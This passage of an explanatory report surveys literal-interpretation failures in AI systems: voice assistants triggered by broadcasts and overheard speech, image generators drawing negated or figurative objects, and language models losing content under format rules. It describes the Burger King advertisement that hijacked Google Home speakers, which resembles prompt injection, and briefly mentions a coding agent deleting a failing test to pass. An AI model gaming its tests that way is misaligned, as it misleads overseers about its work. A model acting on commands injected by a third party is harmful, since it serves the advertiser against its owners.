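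The evidence consists of posts by annoyed owners, so nobody knows how many consoles started. But the posts are consistent about the phrase and the result, and the mechanism is simple. Paul's character meant the command for his own console, but viewers' consoles responded to the exact wording even though no viewer had asked for anything.

In April 2017, Burger King showed a 15-second television advertisement designed to trigger Google Home speakers. In it, an employee leans towards the camera and says, "Okay Google, what is the Whopper burger?" *Burger King's New TV Ad Will Trigger Your Google Devices Without Permission* (Kell, 2017) describes how this woke speakers near the television, which then read out the start of Wikipedia's article on the Whopper. According to IBTimes UK's *Google blocks Burger King's new ad from hijacking voice-activated Google Home devices*, pranksters then edited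 the article to list "toenails" and "cyanide" among the ingredients, until Wikipedia locked the page. Google stopped the advertisement from triggering the speakers the same day.

The advertising agency said in its 2017 Cannes Lions award entry that it activated the speakers intentionally, to turn a 15-second commercial into a 30-second one. It also claimed to have triggered "thousands of devices", but it had an incentive to exaggerate because it was competing for a prize. Unlike Paul's line, this command was meant for the viewers' devices. The problem was that it came from an advertiser rather than someone in the house, which makes the incident closer to prompt injection than to a literal-interpretation error.

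At the Meta Connect conference in September 2025, Meta demonstrated Live AI, a feature of its Ray-Ban glasses that answers questions about what the wearer sees, in front of an audience. A chef, Jack Mancuso, said "Hey Meta, start Live AI" and asked how to begin a steak sauce. The assistant kept replying that he had already combined the base ingredients. Lutz (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg blames bad Wi-Fi* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, blamed the Wi-Fi while on stage.

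Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, later gave a different explanation. The venue's loudspeakers had carried Mancuso's command to the audience, and UploadVR reported that it started Live AI on every pair of Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the building. To protect the demonstration, Meta had sent all Live AI traffic from the building to one development server, which the extra glasses overloaded. "We DDoS'd ourselves," Bosworth said, according to TechRadar, comparing the overload to an attack that floods a server with requests from many machines. The rehearsal had gone well because far fewer people were wearing the glasses.

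Bosworth's account comes from the company that made the mistake, but it explains why the fault appeared only on the day. It also makes this the best recent example of the literal error, because each pair of glasses picked up a genuine, clearly spoken command that the chef meant only for his own pair. The glasses arguably had enough information to distinguish their wearer's voice from a public-address system, since a wearer's mouth is only a few centimetres from the microphones.

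### The conversation that reached a contact

In 2018 an Echo in Portland, Oregon, recorded a couple talking about hardwood floors and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees in Seattle. He rang to say that he thought someone had hacked their device. Amazon confirmed that the Echo had made and sent the recording, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC13 (2018). WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation* gives the company's explanation in full:

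1. The Echo woke up at a word that sounded like "Alexa".
2. It took part of the conversation that followed for a request to send a message.
3. It asked aloud, "To whom?", and matched more of the conversation to a name in the couple's contact list.
4. It said the name aloud, asked whether that was right, and took further conversation for "right".

Nobody had given a command at any point, so this was four hearing errors in a row and not a literal reading.

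Amazon called the sequence unlikely, and for any one household it was. But by 2019 the company had sold more than 100 million devices with Alexa. If each device woke by mistake once a day, and each of the other three errors then had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the whole sequence would happen somewhere in the world about once every ten days. These error rates are invented, and the errors aren't independent, since a conversation about asking a friend for advice would raise the odds of several at once. Still, a manufacturer with that many devices should expect some very unlikely accidents.

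### How often speakers wake up by accident

Two research teams measured false wake-ups in 2020 by playing recorded speech to smart speakers. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television shows, a little over a million words, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They used a camera to detect the lights that show when a speaker is active, then used the subtitles to exclude every activation where someone had spoken the real wake word.

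In the American tests, the worst device was a Harman Kardon speaker with Microsoft's assistant, Cortana. It woke by mistake at 54 different points in the 134 hours of television, or about once every two and a half hours. The rate of 0.95 false wake-ups an hour in the researchers' summary is for the worst combination of speaker and show, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" during *Riverdale*. TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* reported up to 19 activations a day, based on preliminary results that Dubois and colleagues replaced after improving their analysis.

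Schönherr and colleagues tested 11 speakers from eight manufacturers in a soundproof chamber, with a light sensor taped over each indicator light. They played 24-hour samples of television, news and recorded speech, 13 days of material in all, and ran each sample twice. When a speaker lit up, they replayed that moment ten times to confirm the trigger, then listened to check the wake word was absent.

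| Wake word | Confirmed false triggers in 13 days of English audio |
|---|---|
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 |
| Alexa | 100 |
| Computer | 80 |
| Amazon | 67 |
| Echo | 43 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 |
| Hey Siri | 9 |

Voice assistants have mistaken "commuter" for the wake word "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". A car horn in *The Simpsons* activated Alexa. In German, "am Sonntag" ("on Sunday"), a common phrase in weather forecasts, resembles the wake word "Amazon". Amazon's and Google's servers failed to catch many of the false triggers. Across the wake words, the servers accepted about half of them, although Microsoft's accepted only 8 of Cortana's.

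The two studies got very different results for Apple's HomePod. Dubois and colleagues counted 51 false wake-ups in 134 hours, while Schönherr and colleagues found 9 in more than twice as much audio. The ten replays probably explain part of the difference, because most of the activations in the television study occurred in fewer than a quarter of the attempts, and a stricter test would have discarded many of them. The speakers' software and the rooms also differed. Neither study recorded people at home, where there may be less talk than in a television drama but more of it close to the device.

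Both teams excluded the real wake word, so their headline numbers measure hearing errors and are almost no use for studying literal interpretation. Some of the excluded data is more useful. Schönherr and colleagues noted 62 genuine uses of "Amazon" in the news broadcasts, 49 about the company and 13 about fires in the rainforest. Dubois and colleagues found the word "computer" 60 times in their subtitles, and only 12 of those uses woke an Echo. They took this as evidence that the manufacturer tries to ignore a wake word spoken out of context. Another possible explanation is that people say the word differently in the middle of a sentence than when they address a device.

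The public cared more about the recordings than about mistaken orders. Dubois and colleagues found that a tenth of the HomePod's false activations lasted ten seconds or more, long enough to catch something private. At the end of 2024, Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle an American class action over conversations Siri had recorded after accidental activations. Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case in January 2026. Both companies denied wrongdoing, and because they settled, no trial established how often such recordings happened.

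Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, studied six months of failed requests from everyday use of a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. The software could not match these requests, 6–7% of the total, to any function with enough confidence. After removing duplicates and replies given partway through a dialogue, the researchers labelled 3,030 utterances by hand and judged 70.56% to be unintended, such as background talk or a radio.

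This watch had no wake word. It opened its microphone when the user touched the screen or when the assistant started a conversation, for example with a reminder to drink water. Dropping the wake word therefore did not get rid of overheard speech. The 70.56% is a share of the failures, not of everything the watch picked up. The sample also leaves out the more worrying cases, in which overheard speech matched a function and the assistant acted on it.

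### Recognising an advertisement, a voice or a "yes"

Amazon uses *acoustic fingerprints* to keep advertisements from triggering the Echo. A fingerprint is a compact description of a recording that lets software recognise it when it plays again. The Echo that Schönherr and colleagues examined stored 50 fingerprints, mostly of current advertisements for Amazon products, and received about 40 new ones a week. Amazon's servers compared the audio with a larger collection. Fingerprinting would work well for the Xbox advertisement, since Microsoft had the recording before it aired.

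Amazon can't fingerprint remarks on live television in advance. Instead, it looks for a sudden burst of identical audio from many homes and then tells the devices to stop, but by then they have already woken up. The researchers also saw the Echo report matches with commercials that weren't in its database.

Another common suggestion is for the device to learn its owner's voice. Most smart speakers could already do this in 2020, but they used the voice profile only to choose whose calendar or music to offer. They still woke for any voice because manufacturers wanted visitors to be able to use them. A recording of the owner could also fool the voice recognition. In the Dallas case, a strict voice lock would have helped only if the parents had excluded their daughter.

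Asking for confirmation works better against broadcasts than against overheard conversation. A presenter who sets off an Echo by accident will not answer its follow-up question, which is why Snopes doubted the dollhouse purchases. In Portland, the Echo did ask for confirmation, but the software misheard both the request and the answer. A spoken code is harder to produce by accident than "yes" or "right", but people would tire of reciting one to turn on a lamp, so it is practical only for purchases and other actions with serious consequences.

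### Detecting who is being addressed

Device-directed speech detection addresses the missing step of deciding whether speech is meant for the assistant. Mallidi, Maas and colleagues at Amazon describe a classifier for this in *Device-directed Utterance Detection* (2018). It combines the sound of an utterance, its transcript and signals from the speech recogniser. They wanted to reject false wake-ups and let people ask follow-up questions without repeating the wake word.

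The transcript often helps show whether speech is meant for the device, and the sound helps too. *Multimodal Data and Resource Efficient Device-Directed Speech Detection with Large Foundation Models* (2023), from Apple, gives "Set an alarm for 8 AM" as an example of speech meant for the device and "I was trying to do it" as an example of speech meant for someone else. *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) imitates a user turning away to talk to another person by making the voice quieter, dulling the high frequencies and adding faint echoes. When an actor looks into a camera and speaks a perfect command, the transcript doesn't distinguish the actor from a user, and much of the acoustic evidence can fail to as well.

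Amazon's 2018 classifier had an equal error rate of 5.2%, according to *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026). This means that, at the setting where its two error rates are equal, it wrongly accepts 5.2% of background speech and wrongly rejects 5.2% of real requests. If a device without a wake word picked up 1,000 stray remarks and 50 requests in a day, it would act on about 52 of the remarks and 47 of the requests. Word filters have the same problem when offensive messages are rare.

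Saraswat and colleagues tested a check that runs after the assistant has transcribed speech but before it responds. Their data came from a commercial assistant and included 1,309 unintended activations. A language model working alone, set to suppress a response only when its confidence reached 0.90, stopped 25% of them. It also suppressed 11% of genuine requests that had some complication, such as background noise. With a memory of earlier mistakes, drawn from signs such as a user saying "stop", the system caught 41% and wrongly suppressed 6.5%. Both results were better, although the test included some of the interactions the system had learned from.

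Newer speech models can listen while they talk, which lets a conversation run without a wake word before each turn. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 of these models, and its tests included staying silent during speech not addressed to them. The median success rate on that test was 75.4%. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1 scored 93.5% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live scored 79.0%. But a model can score well simply by being slow to speak, and when a reply was called for, GPT-Realtime-2.1 began a proper one in the expected interval only 27.5% of the time.

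*Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 scripted group conversations with synthetic voices to measure how often voice assistants respond when addressed and how often they intrude when they are not. The best of eight open models, MiniCPM-o 4.5, spoke after 95.5% of the requests that named the assistant and intruded on only 4.0% of remarks to other people or devices. PersonaPlex also spoke after nearly every request, but it talked during almost everything else too.

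The researchers also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro written transcripts with the speakers labelled. It chose to respond to 94.7% of requests that named the assistant, but to only 30.4% when it had to infer from context that the request was for the assistant. The model therefore relied heavily on the name even when it had an accurate transcript. In real group recordings, *BEARING* (2026) found that software could use the direction of a voice to tell who was speaking, but that this did little to show whom they were addressing. Accuracy at identifying the addressee stayed near 50–60% for every method tried.

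### The order for 18,000 cups of water

At a drive-through, there is little doubt about whom the customer is addressing. In a widely shared 2025 video, a Taco Bell customer asked the automated ordering system for 18,000 cups of water. The system stopped taking the order and an employee came on the line. People shared the clip as an example of a machine taking a joke literally, but the restaurant didn't fill the order. The customer was presumably trying to trip up the system or reach an employee, and he succeeded either way.

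Sending the order to the kitchen would have been a literal-interpretation error. The clip doesn't show whether the software crashed or handed over an implausible order by design. Either way, the restaurant can set a maximum quantity for each item, which is much easier than working out who is talking to whom. By then, Taco Bell had installed voice ordering at more than 500 drive-throughs. The company said it was reconsidering where to use the system, since staff might do better at busy restaurants with long queues.

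## Image generators that draw negated, figurative and ambiguous words

Text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written prompts, tend to draw the things a prompt mentions, even when the prompt negates them or uses them only as a comparison. A prompt for a desk without a lamp may produce a desk with a lamp on it, and a prompt that describes a coach as fierce as a tiger may produce a tiger. Idioms and words with two meanings cause similar errors.

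*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *over-realization* for cases where an image generator draws something the prompt mentions in a way the prompt does not call for. Much of over-realization needs an explanation other than excessive literalness, because a strictly literal reader of "without a lamp" would leave the lamp out.

### How a prompt becomes a picture

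Most current generators are *diffusion models*, which work roughly like this:

1. In many commercial systems, a language model first rewrites the user's prompt into a longer and more detailed one.
2. A *text encoder* turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers that represents the word in its context.
3. The picture starts as random noise, and a large network removes a little of the noise at a time.
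4. At each step, the network calculates how much weight each part of the picture should give to each word. The technical name for this weighting is *attention*.
5. After anything from four to fifty steps, the noise has become a picture.

Some other generators predict a picture piece by piece from the text and the pieces already generated, much as a language model predicts words. OpenAI has not published how its GPT-Image models work.

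Developers train image generators on billions of captioned pictures. Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025), in *FineGRAIN*, note that captioning software often writes the captions. Captions describe what is in a picture and rarely mention what is absent. In the training data, the word "lamp" therefore nearly always comes with a picture of a lamp, so a network that draws a lamp whenever the word occurs will nearly always be right.

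This explanation is an inference from the data, but measurements of attention fit it. Huang and colleagues compared prompts such as "His vest is as green as a cucumber" with control prompts that ask for the object, such as "His vest is green, and he holds a cucumber". In three models that anyone can download and inspect, the word for the object received 83–90% as much attention in the original prompt as in the control. The words that should have kept the object out, such as "no" and "like", received less attention than ordinary words. Images with more attention on the object's name also contained the error more often, although this correlation doesn't prove that the attention caused the error.

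### Measuring whether "no" has any effect

The largest test of negation is T2I-NSI, which Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) describe in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. It contains 759,869 pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt puts an ambulance on a rural highway and the second specifies that there is not an ambulance on the road. The generator draws a picture from each prompt. Three image-recognition programs then score each picture from 0 to 1 for confidence that it contains an ambulance, and the benchmark uses the median score. The researchers never use these programs to check for "no ambulance", because such programs also handle negation badly.

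The score for a pair, called the Negation Sensitivity Index, is

NSI = presence when requested − presence when negated.

Invented numbers for a lamp show how it behaves:

| What the generator does | Presence when requested | Presence when negated | NSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the lamp out when the prompt excludes it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Draws the lamp either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Can't draw a recognisable lamp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
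| Treats "with" as "without" and the reverse | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |

The three open models scored close to zero on about 152,000 pairs each: 0.038 for FLUX.2, 0.031 for Qwen-Image-2512 and 0.020 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Two closed models scored higher, with 0.093 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and 0.090 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana). These two drew far fewer pairs, using prompts from a different language model, so the researchers also gave the open models GPT-Image-1.5's prompts. The open models averaged 0.027 on those prompts, which put them slightly further behind GPT-Image-1.5. Midjourney v7, also closed, did no better than the open models.

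Complete reversals were rare. Five appeared in about 456,000 automatically labeled results from the open models, and human judges found three in 600. The generators draw much the same picture for "with" and "without" prompts rather than mixing up the two words.

A low score does not prove that a generator misinterpreted the negation. As the table shows, a generator that can't draw a lamp gets the same zero as one that ignores "without". Very few pairs in T2I-NSI had this problem, but the recognition programs cause a bigger one. They gave even the requested objects an average presence of only about 0.64, so no generator could have averaged anywhere near 1. One of the three, CLIP, gave almost identical scores whether the object was there or not, so leaving the object out barely raised a generator's score.

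Human judges looked at 300 of the pairs as drawn by FLUX.2 and by Qwen-Image-2512. They counted 6.2% as full successes, against 0.5% for the automatic labels, so the benchmark's success rates are much too low. But the judges found the unwanted thing visible in 87% of the images made from negated prompts, almost the same as the automatic figure of 85%. The main finding therefore doesn't depend on the faulty scale, at least for those two models.

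The wording of the negation also mattered. All three open models did best when the prompt used an opposite, such as "dirty" for "not clean", and the two weaker ones, like FLUX.2, did worst with a plain "no" or "not". This is what one would expect if mentioning a thing tends to produce it, since a model can draw "dirty" without having to process a "not".

### Passing by chance

Negation is also difficult to test because a generator can ignore the "not" and still pass. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a cup that is not flying", which almost any picture of a cup satisfies. A generator can also satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by drawing no bench.

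NegT2IBench has 4,800 prompts that try to rule out both. A language model chose properties the objects could plausibly have, and every object in the prompt must appear for the picture to pass. The benchmark negates colours, materials and relations such as "behind", and pairs each negated prompt with a positive one about the same objects. The researchers generated 211,200 images with eleven open configurations and scored the images with software that detects objects and measures their positions. On a sample of 600 images, the software agreed with a majority of three human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

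Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. Colour had the largest drop. 85.0% of images passed when the prompt asked for a colour, such as a red cup, but only 31.3% passed when it ruled one out, such as a non-red cup. Across all categories, the picture showed what the prompt had forbidden in 41.5% of the failed statements.

The benchmark uses ten colours, so a generator that ignored the phrase "non-red" and picked a colour at random would satisfy it 90% of the time. Real generators don't choose colours evenly, but the colour result of 31% is so far below 90% that the word "red" must be making them draw red cups.

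Some pictures still pass by chance. If two objects stand side by side, neither is behind the other, so a picture passes "not behind" even if the generator ignored the instruction. Of the negated relations that passed, 19.0% did so only because the software found no clear relation. For depth the figure was 55.5%, which largely explains why depth was the only category where negated prompts did better than positive ones. A control prompt that leaves out the tested property would show how often pictures pass by chance, but Elfatairy and colleagues leave this to future work.

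The results also make it hard to rank generators by how much negation lowers their scores. FLUX.2-klein-9B fell from 72.8% on prompts without negation to 29.0% on negated prompts, while Janus-Pro-7B fell from 55.2% to 54.8%. Janus-Pro-7B had the best score on negated prompts, but its drop was small partly because it was much worse at drawing what people ask for.

### "The coach is as fierce as a tiger"

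Negation is one of several ways to mention a thing without asking for it. Huang and colleagues built a benchmark, OverReal, around four such situations. Each of its 698 prompts has one *target*, the thing that should stay out of the picture or appear only in a special way.

| Situation | Example | Over-realization in eight systems | Over-realization on real users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "no horse anywhere in the scene" | 2–64% | 60% |
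| Someone's thoughts | A woman imagines her dead friend arriving by train | 53–89% | 51% |
| Figure of speech | "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" | 32–62% | 28% |
| Out of view | A toy frog inside a closed desk drawer | 69–95% | 80% |

The coach prompt can turn out in at least four ways. A generator might give the coach a tiger's head. The researchers call this *disruptive* over-realization, because the picture no longer makes sense as the scene the prompt describes. The generator might instead put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner, as Google's Gemini did. This is *silent* over-realization, in which nothing in the picture is wrong in itself, but the tiger is there only because the prompt mentioned one.

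The other two outcomes are correct. One is a stylised poster with a tiger looming behind the coach, which viewers will understand as figurative. The other is a picture with no tiger that shows the fierceness in the coach's face and stance.

Across all four situations, the eight systems over-realized the target in 41% (Ideogram v3) to 73% (Qwen-Image) of images. Whether the silent cases belong in that total is debatable. With figures of speech, silent errors outnumbered disruptive ones in every system, and counting only the disruptive ones lowers the rate for those prompts to 7–28%. With hidden objects, however, most failures were disruptive, such as a closed container drawn with its contents visible.

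The 41–73% range comes largely from prompts that had already made one generator fail, so it does not describe ordinary use. Except for the negation prompts, which came from templates, annotators wrote each prompt by hand, had Gemini draw it three times, and kept it only if at least one picture contained the error. Selecting prompts with Gemini may also have biased the results against Nano Banana, which belongs to the same family. Nano Banana had the highest error rate on hidden objects, 95%, but only the sixth highest when the prompts were not selected this way.

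For comparison, the researchers took 397 prompts that real people had written, choosing them by wording alone. The last column of the table gives the error rates, pooled over the eight systems. A human check suggested that the automatic labels somewhat overcounted errors, and correcting for this lowers the four figures to 51%, 42%, 26% and 68%. The error is therefore common when such wording occurs, but only 202 of 10,000 randomly drawn prompts fell into any of the four groups.

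Coincidence explains little of this. When the researchers replaced the target word with a blank, the target appeared in at most 9% of images for any system and situation. This test is close to the control that NegT2IBench lacks.

OverReal's results also help explain why GPT-Image-1.5 can score only 0.093 on T2I-NSI. The model drew the forbidden object 2% of the time on OverReal's template prompts, which exclude a whole object that has little to do with the scene. Its error rate was 28% on real users' negations, which mostly remove part of the subject, as in a face with no nose or shoes without laces. T2I-NSI likewise includes many negated properties and relations, which are harder to leave out than an unrelated object.

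### Why quality scores reward the error

Developers often use automatic scores to compare image generators. CLIPScore, one of the best known, measures how similar a picture is to its prompt, so drawing a tiger tends to raise the score when the prompt contains the word "tiger". Other scores, such as PickScore, are designed to predict which picture people would prefer.

Huang and colleagues tested this on pairs of images that one generator had made from the same prompt, one with the error and one correct. On CLIPScore, PickScore and HPSv2, the faulty image scored higher in 64–66% of pairs. This was due to the disruptive errors, of which a tiger-headed coach would be typical. When the error was silent, the faulty image scored higher only about half the time. A language model acting as judge picked the correct image in 88% of pairs.

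Image generators also often draw the object that a simile mentions only as a comparison. Wang, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Simile Understanding in Text-to-Image Models*, generated pictures from 1,576 similes comparing something to one of 80 easily detectable objects. Object-detection software found the compared-to object in 30–61% of the pictures, depending on which of five open models generated them. Three annotators rated 500 of the pictures, and the more clearly the object was visible, the worse they thought the picture conveyed the sentence's meaning. The automatic metrics CLIPScore and PickScore barely correlated with the annotators' ratings of meaning.

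A developer who picks the model with the best CLIPScore could therefore end up with one that draws more unwanted tigers. Training a generator to raise its CLIPScore would carry the same risk, for the same reason that a coding agent scored only on whether the tests pass may delete a failing test.

### Rewriting the prompt

One possible remedy for generators drawing whatever is in the prompt is to have a language model rewrite it first. Huang and colleagues tested two commercial rewriters on five open generators. Averaged over the three situations other than hidden objects, Ideogram's rewriter removed 58% of the over-realizations and Qwen's removed 21%.

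The difference comes mostly from what each rewriter does with the target word. For a prompt with no horse in it, Ideogram's rewriter usually describes the scene and doesn't mention horses. Qwen's adds a sentence to the effect that no horse is visible. The researchers sorted the rewritten prompts by how they treated the target and counted the errors:

| Treatment of the target in the rewritten prompt | Images with over-realization |
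|---|---|
| Left out entirely | 2% |
| Explicitly excluded | 38% |
| Mentioned, but not as something to show | 60% |
| Described as visible | 84% |

Spelling out the exclusion can increase errors. With Qwen's rewriter, Qwen-Image's error rate on negated prompts rose from 64% to 81%. The errors in the last row come from the rewriter, which changed the request that the generator then followed. Both rewriters did this with about half of the hidden objects, for example by adding a gap that revealed the contents of a closed box.

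Dropping the word works well for a horse in a bathroom, but not when the target should appear in some form. *Blending Concepts* (2026) tests visual metaphors, which are common in advertising and deliberately combine two things in one image. Leaving one of them out is an error in this test, so a rewriter that always deleted the second half of a comparison would fail. In one example, a claw machine should hold business people, but the open model Z-Image filled it with ordinary toy balls. GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2 generally combined the two things coherently.

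### Two bats at one stadium

*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) found that OpenAI's DALL-E 2, released the same year, often drew both meanings of a word that has two. "A bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced the animal and a wooden bat together in 11 of 12 images. For "a person with chicken legs" and "a fan at a hot sports event", all 12 images for each prompt showed two meanings of the ambiguous word.

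Across 17 prompts of this kind, both meanings appeared in 164 of 204 images (about 80%). The researchers had picked prompts that would show the effect, so the figure doesn't show how often the error occurs in everyday use. Most of the words have a dominant meaning for the model, such as the cooling device for "fan", so the researchers added context that suited the other meaning without excluding the dominant one. More specific wording usually prevented the error. For example, "a fruit bat" produced only the animal.

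A word could also change how the model drew an unrelated object. "A fish and a gold ingot" gave a golden fish in all 12 images, while "a fish and an ingot" never did. When Rassin and colleagues asked DALL-E 2 for a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site, it drew construction cranes as well as the bird, though the word "crane" wasn't in the prompt. Asking for just "a bird" and a construction site did not have this effect. The longer description seems to have led to the idea of a crane, which then produced both the bird and the machine.

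A much smaller model, DALL-E mini, drew only the more common meaning. The researchers suggest that it seemed to do better because it was less able to follow the prompt. DALL-E 2 is several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest, but they show that researchers noticed early on that one mention of a word could produce more in the image than the prompt described.

### Idioms and the newest models

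*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tests image generators on 200 idioms, whose meanings can't be worked out from their separate words. Each idiom appears in a sentence that doesn't explain it, such as one in which a man opens a meeting with a joke "to break the ice". A language model that was given the idiom's meaning wrote questions about what a correct picture should show, and a second model scored each picture out of 100.

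GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's model at the time, scored 75.7 on the idioms. Google's Gemini 2.0 scored 52.4, and twelve open models scored between 25.5 and 48.5. These scores are averages of partial marks, not the percentage of idioms each model drew correctly. The automatic marks agreed only moderately with human ratings.

When GPT-4o first rewrote each sentence as a plain description of the scene, the open models improved sharply. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score rose from 34.4 to 66.8, while GPT-Image-1 gained less than two points. The open models could evidently draw a relaxed meeting but couldn't interpret "break the ice" as one. GPT-Image-1 seems to have mostly managed that interpretation without help.

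Others have since built the step into open systems. *Generation Navigator* (2026), which uses an agent to control an image generator, scored 74.96 on the same idioms, about the same as GPT-Image-1. *Think-Then-Generate* (2026) trained an open model to reason about the prompt before drawing. It scored 68.3 on the whole benchmark, compared with 78.7 for GPT-Image-1. The whole benchmark also covers posters, named things and science.

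Image models have improved a good deal in general quality since GPT-Image-1, the 2025 leader on idioms. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators gave GPT-Image-1 an overall score of 5.25 out of 10 and its successor, GPT Image 2, a score of 9.10. That test doesn't score idioms separately, so it doesn't show whether models have improved on them. The latest evidence on figurative language is from OverReal, where GPT-Image-1.5 over-realized 51% of the hand-picked figurative prompts and 22% of the real ones.

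*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests the newest models on other kinds of difficult prompt. It has 801 very hard prompts, such as a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. Google's Nano Banana Pro met every hard requirement in 23.9% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 in 14.9%. The part of the test closest to this section asks for scenes that go against expectation, such as a football team celebrating last place. Nano Banana Pro succeeded on 27.8% of those.

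Rewriting helped here too. GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9% to 33.0% when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts. The largest gain was on prompts that require a calculation, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, where a rewriter can work out the numbers in advance. The rewriter helped by adding information the generator needed, whereas in OverReal it helped to remove a word that misled the generator. The gain suggests that even the newest image models still fail to do much of the necessary reasoning when given the user's original prompt. It doesn't show how often they take idioms literally, for example by drawing real ice for "break the ice".

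### Literal readings or failures of comprehension?

One could argue that these errors are not literal interpretation, because a network that draws a tiger whenever "tiger" occurs in the prompt isn't interpreting the sentence at all.

Huang and colleagues looked for where the meaning gets lost. They trained a simple classifier to tell "as fierce as a tiger" from "standing next to a tiger", using only the numbers that the text encoder produces for the word "tiger". On negation, thoughts and figures of speech, the classifier was right 81–100% of the time, depending on the encoder. On hidden objects, it was close to chance. This suggests that the information usually reaches the drawing network, except when the object is hidden. It is weak evidence of understanding, however, because the classifier may only be detecting which words are nearby.

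Qwen-Image's text encoder is a language model that can answer questions, so the researchers could test it more directly by asking whether the target would be visible if someone drew the prompt exactly as described. The encoder correctly answered "no" for all the negated prompts, 84% of the figurative ones and 75% of those about thoughts, but only 56% of those about hidden objects. Qwen-Image nevertheless drew the target in more than half of its images. Much of the error in this system comes from the drawing network, which fails to use a distinction that the encoder can make.

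When the researchers added "No tiger should appear in the image", or the equivalent for other targets, the share of GPT-Image-1.5's figurative images showing the target fell from 57% to 8%. The model can leave the tiger out, but it tends to draw one when the prompt only mentions it. In the five open models, the same sentence raised the share from 54% to 66%, presumably because it mentions the tiger a second time.

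A picture counts as a literal-interpretation error if it fits a defensible reading of the prompt, defeats the user's purpose, and comes from a system that could have worked out that purpose. The lamp on the desk does not meet the first condition, since no reading of "without a lamp" includes a lamp. In the open models the cause seems closer to a slip in execution, though it looks like disobedience to the user.

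Similes mostly fail for the same reason. Even read literally, "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" describes how fierce he is and doesn't put a tiger in the scene. An image that gives the coach a tiger's head is wrong. One that puts a tiger on a banner is less clearly wrong, because nothing in the sentence rules it out. The banner may do no harm if the image shows the fierce coach the user wanted, but it shows the wrong mascot if the team is called the Bears.

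In OverReal's prompts about thoughts and hidden objects, some errors are clear and others are debatable. One prompt describes Maya at a ridge, terrified because she believes there is a tiger there. She could be right, so a picture with a real tiger fits the words. In a prompt about a dead friend, the friend can't really be standing on the platform, so drawing them there is an error. Another prompt has Tom reading a letter from his mother that says "I miss you", and the benchmark counts it as an error if the page faces the viewer instead of Tom. But a user who quotes the letter may well want people to be able to read it. When a prompt puts "Good luck!" on the hidden side of a whiteboard, showing the words is clearly an error.

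For the prompt "a bat is flying", DALL-E 2 drew both the animal and a baseball bat. Either one alone would fit the prompt, but both together do not, because the sentence mentions only one bat. A wooden bat flying alone over a stadium would be a better example of a literal-interpretation error than anything DALL-E 2 produced from that prompt.

Idioms are the clearest case. A picture of a man hammering at a block of ice in a meeting room matches the words "break the ice" but misses the point of the sentence, which is about putting people at ease. Anyone who knows the phrase can tell what it means here because the prompt mentions a joke and a meeting. Stable Diffusion 3.5 may not have been able to work this out alone, in which case the third condition fails and the picture shows a lack of knowledge. That explanation is weaker for a commercial service that passes every prompt through a language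 model before generating the image.

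## Answers that obey a format rule and lose content

A *format constraint* is an instruction about the form of an answer, such as a ban on commas or a request for a layout that software can read. It isn't supposed to change what the answer says. Language models usually obey a ban on a word or punctuation mark, but their answers can lose much of their content as a result.

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, questions such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms." They then asked the same questions with the added sentence "Do not use any commas in your response." Llama's answers averaged 685 tokens (words or pieces of words) without the ban and 297 with it. Unlike a word limit, a ban on commas doesn't require a shorter answer, because gradient descent can be explained in sentences that need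 no commas.

### Measuring what the answers lost

The experiment used 40 questions, divided equally between explanations, practical advice, comparisons and technical topics. Each question came with one of eight rules. Six rules each banned one feature (commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or a set of linking words such as "however"), and the other two combined bans. The language model GPT-4o then received the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly it covered the topic.

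| Model | Fall in comprehensiveness score | Pairs in which the unrestricted answer won |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 17% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31% | 99% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 99% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 38% | 96% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 38% | 99% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48% | nearly 100% |

A fall of 31%, for example, means that the score dropped from about 9 to about 6, not that 31% of the facts disappeared. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give the overall range as 14–48%, because a second judge put Mistral's loss at 14%.

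All seven models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment provides little evidence about the best current models. The 70-billion-parameter Llama lost more than the 8-billion-parameter one, so size alone did not prevent the loss.

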